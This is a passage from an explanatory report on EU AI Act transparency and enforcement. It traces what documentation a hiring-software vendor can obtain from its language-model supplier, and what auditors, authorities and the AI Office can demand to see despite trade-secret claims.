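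These accuracy figures measure agreement with what uploaders declared or what keywords in their descriptions suggested. For licences, that standard is doubtful, because the Data Provenance Initiative found many wrong dataset licences on hosting sites. SemFin may therefore learn to predict the licence an uploader would have entered, including the usual mistakes. It also takes the parent's name from the model's own files, so it can work out how a model was derived from a declared parent but cannot detect a parent that the maker concealed.

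SemFin is most useful for drafting a bill of materials or picking out models to check more closely. If the CV vendor used it to fill in a missing licence, the vendor should mark the entry as inferred and ask the model's maker to confirm it. A correct guess about the type of model may save an engineer an hour, but even a 90% probability that a licence allows commercial use does not give the vendor permission to sell its software.

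## How much information reaches the firms further down the chain?

Companies that build on another firm's AI model usually learn how to connect to it and what they may not use it for. They rarely learn much about its training data, and some cannot find out how the supplier will handle new versions. The CV vendor can find out some of this through its own tests, but for many questions it depends on the model supplier's answers.

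### What the provider of a recruitment system must prove

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to establish what evidence the AI Act requires from a provider in the vendor's position. Six of the authors work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The paper examines a typical design, not a product in use. In this design, a language model from another company helps to read CVs and job descriptions, score the applicants and draw up a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. The provider does not train or fine-tune the model.

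The team divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and wrote between 1 and 22 questions for each, 488 in all. The articles cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Article 10, for example, requires data governance to cover design choices. The team turned this into ten questions, including what format the CVs come in, how the software extracts their content, and whether the test data represent real use. A CV vendor that answered them carefully might discover that its software drops second pages. For Article 15, the team asked about events in third-party systems that could cause errors, such as an update to the language model.

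Developers answer with test results, logs and design documents, and compliance staff use these to check that the system satisfies every item. Some of the evidence is available only if the language model is open:

| What the provider must explain | Evidence for any model | Additional evidence for an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a CV should predict job performance | Instructions given to the model; tests that remove one item from a CV and compare the scores | Analysis of how much each feature counts inside the model |
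| How the system calculates a score | The supplier's model card; reasons for the chosen performance measures | The scoring method and its intermediate steps |
| How a recruiter can interpret a score | Explanation methods applied to the system's outputs | Explanation methods applied to the model's internal representation of the text |
| How the provider notices faults in the model | Version control, monitoring, a fallback | Internal tests that detect a decline after a model change |

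The last row overstates the difference, because a vendor can also detect many declines in a closed model by resending the same CVs after every update. But the vendor cannot examine the calculation behind a lower score or find out what in the training data might have caused it.

Punzi and colleagues argue that the file for downstream providers (Annex XII) contains too little information to close this gap. The vendor carries out the conformity assessment and is legally responsible for it, but the supplier has to explain its training methods and design choices only to authorities. They call the vendor's file a strict subset of the authorities' file, though it adds a few details about integration. The Code of Practice largely follows the two annexes, so they think it leaves the problem unsolved. The gap then affects the employer, which has to oversee a system that even its provider only partly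 understands, and the applicant, who may receive a poorer explanation.

This argument is based on the legal texts. The researchers did not count how many of the 488 questions a real supplier's file answered, and a supplier may provide more than the minimum. They have not yet tested the toolkit in a user study, so it is unknown how long a company needs to work through the questions or whether two teams would judge the same evidence the same way.

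### Explanations that get worse at every step

Information can also lose accuracy as companies pass it on. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied this with a mathematical model of a hiring tool that uses other companies' services. They write the tool as

f(x) = h(x, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x))

Here x stands for the applicant's details, f₁ to fₙ are the suppliers' models, and h is the company's own model, which combines their outputs. In the CV case, f₁ would be the language model that rates the CV, and h would be the vendor's ranking model.

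The researchers consider explanations that approximate a model with simple rates of change for inputs close to one applicant's, such as "one more year of leading a team adds two points". A common method, LIME, makes many small changes to the input and fits a straight-line formula to the results. A company that cannot examine its supplier's model this way has to multiply its own rates by the ones the supplier reports.

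Suppose one more year of leading a team really raises the language model's rating by 0.5, and each rating point raises the final score by 4, so the year adds 2 points. If the supplier reports 0.4 instead of 0.5 and the vendor estimates 3.6 instead of 4, the vendor will tell the employer that the year adds 1.44 points, because the supplier's 20% error and the vendor's 10% error combine into a 28% error.

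For a simple chain of d companies, Hopkins and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in the last company's explanation:

E_last ≤ C^(d−1) · E_first + K · (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

E_first and E_last are the expected squared errors of the first and last company's explanations. C depends on how strongly each model reacts to its inputs and how noisy the estimates are, and K reflects the new error that each company adds. If E_first and K are both 0.01 and C is 1.5, the limit on E_last is about 0.05 for three companies and 0.13 for five. This exponential growth, which the researchers emphasise, occurs only if C is greater than 1. If C is 0.5, the limit stays below 0.02 however long the chain becomes.

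They also simulated chains of small neural networks. They invented applicants with 12 features and ran 50 trials, each with 100 applicants. For every applicant, they compared the explanation passed along the chain to one calculated with access to all the models. The two explanations differed more as the chain grew longer and as each company used more suppliers.

The researchers then measured how much an applicant would have to change in the direction the explanation suggested to reverse the decision. Applicants who followed the passed-along explanation consistently had to change more. In the CV case, an applicant might spend a year earning a certificate when a few months of leading a team would have been enough.

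The simulation contained no language models or real CVs, and the proof covers only this type of numerical explanation, so it does not show that written documentation degrades at the same rate. The vendor could also avoid the problem by varying each CV and running it through the whole system, but one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of requests to the language model. At 1,000 requests each, explanations for 4,000 applicants would require four million requests instead of 4,000. The vendor could reduce that number by calculating explanations only for applicants who ask.

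The researchers also show that making a base model fair by one definition changes the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for everyone who fine-tunes it, even if they use another definition. A vendor that fine-tunes a model therefore has reason to ask which fairness measures its supplier applied. They also point out that companies usually know their direct suppliers but not their suppliers' suppliers. If a data broker sold the same CVs to the model supplier for training and to the vendor for testing, the test results would look too good, and both companies might fail to notice.

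### What the largest suppliers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses each year what the makers of general-purpose models disclose to the public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of the indicators, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use.

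Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The overall average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it fell. Five of the large suppliers took part in all three editions:

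| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Part of the decline comes from a harder test. In 2025, the researchers replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators, made several stricter, and assessed a somewhat different group of companies. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had given before. AI21 Labs no longer said how much data it had used, and OpenAI no longer named its provider of computing power.

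Another withdrawn disclosure matters more to a company like the CV vendor. In 2024, Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan language models and give them time to switch. In 2025, it disclosed no such protocol for its newer Nova models, although its cloud service showed each model's stage in its life cycle. All 13 companies published a log of changes, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, had no public protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Customers of those six can read about a change afterwards but may not know how to prepare for the next one.

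The companies disclosed much more about rules and safeguards than about data or use:

| Topic | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for downstream developers and users | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Release of the model | 69% |
| Risks | 32% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Who uses the model and in which products | 29% |
| Amount and type of use | 25% |
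| Size, languages and content of the data | 15% |

Eight companies met none of the five indicators on the size, content and accessibility of their data. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise the model, so buyers cannot tell how much any overlap inflated the scores.

Suppliers also lack information, as the low figures for use show. IBM and Writer explained that they did not receive enough data from deployers to know how or how much customers used their models. If a supplier does not know that its model is used to rank CVs, it cannot warn the vendor about a problem specific to hiring.

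The index measures public disclosure, so it can miss what a supplier tells paying customers in confidence. It also partly measures effort, since the companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. It assessed models from the first half of 2025, before the EU could fine suppliers. Most large suppliers have since published summaries of their training content, which should raise some of the data scores, but many summaries are vague, which will limit the gain.

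### Model cards on public repositories

Developers who use open models get most of their information from model cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 models most downloaded on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found cards for 498 of them, but the cards varied widely in quality and structure.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated bills of materials from Hugging Face models and checked which fields could be filled. Names and other identifying details were almost always there, but most of the information from model cards and most of the governance information was missing. Many descriptions had little content, so counting filled-in fields made the documentation look better than it was.

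Model cards cover technical topics most often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a sample of 100 cards, of which more than 90% covered the model's architecture, its test results and the computing power it needs. About 60% named unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered how to interpret the model's outputs. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards of especially popular models and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. Those 18 cards were more than twice as long as the typical card among popular models, so they probably show better practice than most.

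Downloading a model's weights does not give a firm records of the data used to train it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A vendor that chooses one of these models can examine every weight and still not know which texts the model was trained on. Fuller disclosure is possible. A Swiss public consortium described in the same report released its model's weights, data and training code.

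### What developers ask for, and whom they hold responsible

Developers who reuse models often ask for more basic help than the AI Act's annexes suggest. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) lists 115 difficulties with documentation and information. In 61 of them, developers needed guidance on a task, such as using a function with their own model or adapting it to their hardware. Another 26 concerned missing, outdated or misleading documentation. In 18, developers wanted further resources, including the original training settings and scripts.

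Developers who want a program to run ask different questions from compliance officers who have to prove that it treats applicants fairly. If suppliers respond mainly to developers, they will improve their installation guides and leave questions about bias unanswered.

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, helps explain why sometimes no one takes responsibility for those questions. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities about the questions in guidelines for responsible AI. The engineers often thought such questions were not theirs to answer, or that they had no power to act on them. Many assumed the work belonged to people earlier or later in the chain.

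Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, which means building software from separate parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity speeds up development, but it also lets each engineer treat harm as a property of the finished product. In the CV case, the parser's author could see fairness as a matter for the ranking model, the vendor could blame the language model, and the model supplier could say that it never sold a hiring tool.

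The two researchers doubt that general checklists will change this, because such lists are written as if one person could see and control the whole system. They suggest starting from the relationships an engineer already has, such as those with the people who supply the data or use the component. The study cannot show how common these attitudes are, because it is based on only 27 interviews, and it predates the AI Act's duties. But it suggests that a legal right to information will achieve little if the engineer who receives the request does not consider answering it part of the job.

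### Why suppliers hold information back

Suppliers can reasonably argue for limiting what they tell customers, partly because they cannot foresee every use. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that the makers of large models are unlikely to have the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt them to many different fields. A model supplier may know little about recruitment, for example, and a customer can change the model or weaken its safety features.

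This is a good reason not to make the supplier test every product, but it does not justify withholding facts about the model itself. The vendor can test how its system treats career breaks if the supplier tells it which languages the training data covered and which biases earlier tests revealed. Hiring is also a foreseeable use, since the AI Act lists it as high-risk. Punzi and colleagues propose that suppliers state clearly whether, and under what conditions, their models suit high-risk systems. This would keep a vendor from building a product on an unsuitable model.

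Confidentiality is a stronger argument for withholding information. Google told Wan and colleagues that competitors could work out its methods by combining figures for computing power and model size with other details, and that attackers might also benefit. Anthropic said it left 27 of the 100 indicators unanswered to protect proprietary information. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their data, and a published list of risks could help a customer sue.

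These are mainly arguments against publication. A supplier can still give sensitive details to one customer under a confidentiality agreement, within the limits of trade-secret law. It can also tell the customer about a new version or share test results for different groups without revealing how it built the model. IBM met all 34 indicators on data, computing power and other resources, so a company can disclose a lot and still sell its models. However, IBM put the cost of one of its small Granite models at about $10 million, and a company that spends far more on training may have more secrets to protect.

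The third concern is the work of answering every customer. If 10,000 companies each sent a supplier the 488 questions from the recruitment toolkit, the supplier would have to write almost five million answers. But most answers about the model would be the same for everyone, so the supplier could write them once and keep them up to date. OpenAI already has a web form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, where companies can request its model documentation.

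The transparency index gives some idea of how much work this reporting takes. The seven companies that prepared their own reports had four weeks to cover all 100 indicators, with up to two more on request. One company declined to take part, saying its team was too busy. A few weeks of work is modest for a large supplier whose file serves thousands of customers, but a small developer that gives its model away may find it hard to spare the time.

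### Contracts and bargaining power

The AI Act will require vendors and their suppliers to have a written agreement, which could cover what the standard file omits, such as bias test results and help with investigating complaints. But few small companies have lawyers who specialise in AI.

In 2023, the Community of Practice on Public Procurement of AI, a European network of public buyers, published template contract clauses with the Commission's support. They cover the purchase of a finished system, so they fit the contract between the employer and the vendor better than the one between the vendor and the model supplier. The Society for Computers & Law, a British association of technology lawyers, also offers sample clauses, which divide responsibilities under the AI Act.

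The AI Office may publish voluntary terms for that second contract, but Punzi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it had not yet done so. Vendors of hiring software need agreements by December 2027, and negotiations with a large supplier can take months. If the voluntary terms come late, many vendors will already have signed whatever their suppliers offered.

Even a good template does not give a small customer the power to insist that a supplier use it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which a few well-resourced companies make the most advanced models. Customers adapt their products to one model's quirks and to the supplier's other tools, which makes switching expensive. The CV vendor, for instance, would have to rewrite its instructions, retrain its ranking model and repeat its tests. Large business customers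 can still influence suppliers, so a bank may obtain contract clauses that a vendor with ten employees cannot.

Open models improve the vendor's position somewhat. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 was only three points behind the leading closed one on a general capability index, and it cost 60% as much. This makes the vendor's threat to leave more credible than it was when closed models were far ahead. An open model also stays the same until the vendor replaces it, which removes the risk of an unannounced update. But the vendor would have to run the model itself or pay someone else to do so.

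### Complaints to the AI Office

A vendor that cannot get the required file from its supplier can now complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out the procedure and was published two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. The vendor has to fill in and sign a form, explain why it counts as a downstream provider, and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the case. It can write in any official EU language. Article 89, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, also requires it to name the supplier's point of contact, describe the facts and identify the rule it believes the supplier broke.

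The channel covers Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to provide the file, the copyright policy and the summary of training content. The vendor has a simple case if the supplier sends nothing. If the file covers each heading in one vague sentence, the vendor can argue that it does not give the "good understanding" of the model that Article 53 requires, but this is harder to prove because the vendor has to show what is missing without having seen the full contents.

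The channel excludes several likely disputes. It covers only the rules for general-purpose models, so a vendor cannot use it to complain that a supplier refused to sign the written agreement under Article 25(4) or broke one. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* does not help either, because it accepts only complaints about AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, so the vendor would have to go to a national authority or a court. A complaint about a missing file may also be premature until August 2027 if the model was already on the market before August 2025.

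According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, these complaints are meant to support the AI Office's monitoring. The Commission does not promise to obtain the file for the vendor or to decide by a certain date. A complaint may therefore improve the documentation for all of a supplier's customers, but perhaps too late for the product that prompted it.

Vendors may also hesitate to complain about a company they depend on. They must identify themselves to the Commission, which promises confidentiality, but the supplier can probably guess who complained if only one customer has spent months asking for bias test results. People with a professional connection to a provider or deployer can instead use the Commission's whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports of violations that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust.

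## What can auditors and authorities demand to see, and what may stay secret?

A company further down the chain has to negotiate for information, or complain that it is missing. An authority can order a company to hand it over, but must then keep most of it confidential. Before any authority gets involved, the vendor must decide whether the CV software complies with the AI Act, because the law leaves that decision to vendors of hiring software.

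### Self-assessment, notified bodies and public supervision

A vendor that assesses its own software follows the internal control procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the requirements, and checks that it developed the software as documented. It can hire an outside auditor for this, but the Act gives the auditor no rights of its own, so the auditor sees only what the contract with the vendor allows.

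Member states approve outside assessors called notified bodies. These must be independent of the providers whose systems they examine, although providers may choose any notified body in the EU (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Market surveillance authorities act only after a system is sold, when they can request documents, evaluate the system and impose fines.

The European Commission's *Article 43* and the July 2026 amendments determine who assesses a high-risk system before sale:

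| System | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems for which such standards are missing, restricted or only partly applied | A notified body |
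| Products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law prescribes, with the AI requirements added to the assessment |

If a biometric system is meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. If the harmonised standards are still unavailable in December 2027 and the Commission has issued no specifications, providers will not be able to assess their own biometric systems.

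The European Union act of July 2026 clarified that a manufacturer of a regulated product does not need assessment by a notified body merely because the product contains high-risk AI. Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. They can still skip it, but only if they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

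Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, doubts that the line between these groups follows the risk. Medical software that recommends or makes decisions needs an outside assessment, while software used for social benefits or law enforcement may not need one, although it could do comparable harm. The Commission wanted to limit the burden on companies and on notified bodies, which first have to build capacity. It can later extend outside assessment to hiring and the other Annex III uses without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available.

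An outside assessor might have asked the CV vendor why its test set contained no career breaks. According to Söderlund, notified bodies see largely the same documentation and data as authorities, and they can demand further tests or run their own. They can obtain a model's relevant parameters but not its source code. The Commission's original proposal would have given them both. Their tests are also limited, because a model that passes on one dataset may fail badly on another.

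### What a national authority can demand from the vendor

In the European Commission's text, Article 74(12) requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets. The access must be relevant and limited to what the authority needs for its tasks. Where appropriate, the authority can get this access remotely, for instance through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

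Source code is harder to obtain. Under Article 74(13), the authority has to give reasons for its request and meet both of these conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted the tests, audits and checks that it can base on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

The authority often will not need the code. To find out whether the CV software drops second pages, the authority can submit a few hundred two-page CVs and look at the extracted text. If the fault affects only files from one old word processor, these tests might miss it, and the authority would then have a good argument for reading the parser's code.

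The wording on datasets may leave a gap. The vendor removed 80,000 CVs before it assembled its training set, so it could argue that these were never among the datasets "used for the development" of the system. The authority would then have to rely on its broader powers under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. According to Söderlund, these powers let it demand any relevant documents, technical specifications and data, make unannounced inspections and enter premises. Article 74 extends the regulation to all operators under the AI Act, so the authority can also ask the employer to say who raised the cut-off to 65 and why.

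If the vendor has no technical documentation or CE marking, the authority can set a deadline to correct this. If the vendor misses the deadline, the authority can restrict sales or have the product withdrawn.

The authority responsible for these checks depends on how the AI system is used. The financial supervisor normally oversees AI in financial services. A bank would therefore answer to its usual supervisor for a system that scores loan applicants, but probably to the general authority for one that ranks job applicants, because hiring has no direct connection with a financial service. Data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies oversee systems for law enforcement, border control and the courts.

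These powers will have little effect on hiring software until December 2027. Article 74 already applies, but vendors do not yet have to write the documentation it covers.

### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

An equality body may want to know whether the software marks down women who took time off to raise children. Article 77 gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, access to the information and documentation they need for their work. Since the July amendments, they must send these requests to the market surveillance authority. The authority must provide access without undue delay, in accessible language and a machine-readable format, and must get the material from the vendor or employer if necessary. If the documents do not show whether someone's rights were infringed, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test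 of the system.

Under this arrangement, the vendor does not have to answer several bodies separately, but the equality body depends on how quickly the market surveillance authority works. The amendments leave other powers intact, so a data protection authority, for example, can still question the employer directly under the GDPR.

### When the missing information concerns the language model

Suppose the authority suspects that a new version of the language model lowered the applicant's score, but the vendor does not have the evidence and the model supplier refuses to provide it. The European Commission's *Article 75* lets an authority that has made "all appropriate efforts" send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must then enforce access and pass on the relevant information within 30 days. A vendor that complains about a missing file gets no such deadline. However, the AI Office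 decides what is relevant, and the authority receives information about the model, not access to it.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can get this information from the supplier under Article 91. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, the Commission may demand the supplier's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Before the formal request, the Office may question the supplier informally in a "structured dialogue".

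If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. *Article 92* of the Act also allows such evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the member states' AI Board, and the European Commission can appoint outside experts to test the model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is answering. The Commission can demand every level of access that the supplier's own employees have. It can also set a minimum speed so that a supplier cannot obstruct an evaluation by answering slowly.

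The supplier may have to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's testers do, so that it cannot learn which questions they asked and adjust the model to them. When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they had contracts with one in at least the 12 months before the evaluation. The supplier can object to an expert, giving its reasons.

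If the case began with a complaint from a downstream provider such as the CV vendor, the Commission must hear the vendor before closing proceedings without a finding. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before proceedings begin.

### When the AI Office supervises the whole system

If the model supplier sold its own CV-ranking product, the AI Office would take over from the national authority. Article 75 gives the Office this exclusive role even if the model comes from another company in the same group, and extends it to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in critical infrastructure, regulated products and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. An employer that merely buys the product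 would also still answer to its national authority, because the Office's exclusive role does not cover buyers.

The July amendments added four articles on this role. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority and can ask for information in two ways. A company may decline a "simple request", but it can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading information. If the AI Office requests the information by formal decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer.

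During an inspection, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. The AI Office can also order a company to explain its system and to keep all the data needed for the investigation. The order to keep data could be decisive in a case like the applicant's, because the vendor may otherwise delete its logs after six months.

Article 75b lets the company offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding instead of pursuing the case. Under Article 75c, the Office must present its preliminary findings before deciding that a company broke the rules. It can impose fines, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion averages €10 million a day, so it could pay up to €500,000 for each day it withheld an answer.

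Article 75d protects the company's rights of defence. The company can see the AI Office's file, but on terms that protect other companies' business secrets. The Office must publish its decisions under Articles 75b and 75c, including the names of the parties and any penalties.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor test

An auditor who can only send queries to the software can still test a lot. To find out whether it penalises career breaks, she can submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year gap and compare the scores. If the difference within a pair varies by about 6 points for other reasons, 600 pairs reduce the uncertainty of the average difference to about a quarter of a point (6/√600), so she would clearly see an average penalty of one point.

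These tests would not explain the penalty and could miss a fault that appears only in unusual CVs. The vendor might also recognise her queries and answer them with a version of the software that its customers don't use.

Each further kind of access answers questions that the others leave open:

| Access | What she could establish in the CV case | What she still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether a career break lowers the score; whether the second page survives conversion | Why this happens, and whether customers get the same version |
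| Code and model internals | Whether the file in use has the same hash as the one that passed the tests; which line of code drops the page; which parts of a CV change the calculation | Why the vendor treats past hiring decisions as a measure of quality |
| Documents, datasets and staff | Who decided to drop CVs with gaps and for what reason; what the tests covered; when the parser changed | Whether the documents describe the software in use |

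Access to a model's internals also lets the auditor run membership tests and check whether the model was derived from a suspected parent model. If she can change the model's internal state, she can alter one part of the calculation at a time and see whether the score changes.

Staff can explain things that nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention in five minutes that the team dropped CVs with gaps because the parser kept misreading the dates. Inferring that from the data would take weeks. Söderlund reports a proposal by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski to give a board of technical experts access to source code, training data and interviews with the data scientists.

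Under EU law, the national authority starts with the vendor's documents and datasets, can test the software, and gets the code last. That order suits a system whose faults are mostly in its data. Only the AI Office can access the language model's weights, so a national authority that wants to know why the model rates career breaks poorly depends on what the Office finds and passes on.

### The case for full disclosure to a few

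The legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed "qualified transparency", which means full disclosure, including of source code, to a trusted body that must keep what it sees confidential. This body has the expertise and authority to act on what it learns.

Söderlund argues that the AI Act puts this idea into practice. She observes that much of AI's opacity is legal rather than technical. A decision tree with ten branches is easy to follow, but it is a black box to outsiders if its maker keeps it secret. AI companies rely heavily on trade-secret law because their systems often fit poorly under patent and copyright law. Information qualifies as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection can last indefinitely.

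There are legitimate reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy a published ranking method, applicants could fill their CVs with the words it scores highly, and training data may contain personal details. But secrecy can also hide unrepresentative data, programming mistakes or information that a company collected without permission.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. Söderlund reads the AI Act as such a law. It lists what authorities may see and does not exempt trade secrets, but Article 78 obliges everyone involved in enforcement to protect confidential business information, including source code. The CV vendor therefore cannot refuse to provide its documentation merely because its ranking method is secret, and the authority cannot pass the method to a competitor.

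She also suggests that the Act may shrink the range of trade secrets, because information that companies must disclose under common standards becomes generally known. This is less convincing, because a particular vendor's data filter remains secret if only the authority sees it, even though a standard can make it generally known that vendors record how they filter their data.

Qualified transparency works only if the trusted body is competent, independent and able to impose sanctions. Söderlund cites the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation into whether Google favoured its own services in search results. The agency closed the case with a short statement, and Pasquale suggested that political appointees had overruled a recommendation to sue. Similar allegations in the EU led to a fine of €2.42 billion in 2017.

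She has doubts about how authorities will use their powers. Most Annex III systems reach the market after the provider itself declares that they comply, so authorities will examine them only if they choose to. Authorities also have to watch for prohibited practices and enforce other transparency rules, often with responsibilities split among several agencies. Many data protection authorities have lacked money to enforce the GDPR, and AI specialists are scarce and expensive. Some governments might keep enforcement weak to attract companies. Even an authority that can inspect every parameter may be unable to explain why a language model gave a CV a low rating.

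### Who decides what the authority sees

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, are more sceptical. They distinguish disclosure, in which an outsider sees the original material, from communication, in which a company describes material that stays hidden and can choose what to emphasise. They argue that the draft AI Act relied mainly on communication, because even authorities would mostly read reports and documentation that providers had written.

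Software-generated explanations have the same weakness, in their view. Many of them come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out that a perfectly faithful imitation would equal the original, so the simpler model must be wrong in places. Its maker chooses which simplification to present, and researchers have deliberately built explanations that hide a model's bias from auditors. The CV vendor could, for instance, present an explanation that gives weight to "recent experience" without mentioning that career breaks reduce it.

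The final Act answers part of this criticism. Authorities can examine the raw datasets and run their own tests, so they don't have to accept the vendor's description. Busuioc and colleagues acknowledged that the draft allowed this too. Article 85 of the final Act also lets affected people complain to an authority, which the draft did not.

Providers still monitor their own products after sale and report serious incidents themselves, so an authority may first hear of a problem from the company that caused it. The rejected applicant can now complain, but she cannot know that the vendor dropped 80,000 CVs. Journalists and researchers often notice such problems first, but confidentiality rules limit what an authority may share with them.

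Busuioc and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a learning algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Victims who challenged its results were told that officials could not see what had gone into them. The Netherlands Court of Auditors later found that ministries knew little about algorithms they had outsourced. Busuioc and colleagues therefore suggest that public bodies require suppliers of high-risk systems to give up secrecy as a condition of sale. A ministry has the buying power to insist on this, but a private employer with 50 staff probably does not.

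Rudin questions the argument that secrecy prevents cheating, noting that in a well-designed system, trying to improve one's score should also improve what the score measures, as when someone pays off debts to get a better credit rating. The same applies to a job applicant who gains experience leading a team, but less so to one who only adds the word "leadership" to her CV.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Söderlund shows that the law lets authorities look beyond a company's own description. Busuioc and colleagues are right that outsiders then have to trust the authority's judgement, as the public had to in the American Google case. Articles 75b and 75c reduce this problem for the AI Office by requiring it to publish its decisions. This duty appears to extend to decisions to close a case without a finding, so the Office would at least have to publish its conclusion.

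### Can a trade-secret claim delay an investigation?

A company with a weak case may still gain time by arguing about confidentiality. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, an article on an Oxford law faculty blog, Gauci contends that Article 78 invites this. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess a risk, and the Act does not define that phrase. A company, however, can call something a trade secret with little proof. The Act sets no procedure or deadline for resolving disputes over what an authority may see, so the authority might have to win one before it can start investigating.

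Gauci, a partner in a Maltese law firm, gives no example of a company delaying an AI Act investigation in this way, and authorities have hardly been able to use their powers over most high-risk systems so far. Article 78 contains no right to refuse and mainly governs how authorities treat what they receive, which supports Söderlund's reading. But a right of access without a timetable can be slow to enforce, and the applicant's log might disappear in the meantime.

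The Court of Justice's Dun & Bradstreet judgment of February 2025 weakens the company's position. According to Gauci, the court held that a company cannot refuse disclosure simply by invoking trade secrets. An authority or court must weigh secrecy against the other person's rights in each case. The judgment concerned an individual's rights under the GDPR, so it does not directly settle disputes under the AI Act. Still, if a company cannot decide for itself what to withhold from a customer, there seems to be little reason to let it do so with a regulator that must keep the material confidential.

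Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality. If they fail to do so, authorities would automatically get access in a secure environment. He also wants secure rooms where cleared experts can examine algorithms, like those he says financial regulators use for trading software.

EU law now provides for some of this, but mainly at the AI Office. In proceedings over general-purpose models, a supplier accused of breaking the rules can have named outside lawyers and technical experts read the Commission's unredacted file, but they may not pass on what they read. The supplier's own employees see only a redacted version. This protects the secrets of a complainant such as the CV vendor while still letting the supplier defend itself. The AI Office can also set deadlines and impose daily penalties on companies whose systems it supervises. The July amendments did not create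 an equivalent procedure for national authorities, which will supervise most vendors of hiring software.

Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid some of these disputes, because they confirm a calculation without revealing the model. But an authority that wants to know why the vendor chose its employment-gap filter needs access to the documents and the people who wrote them.

### The first requests for information

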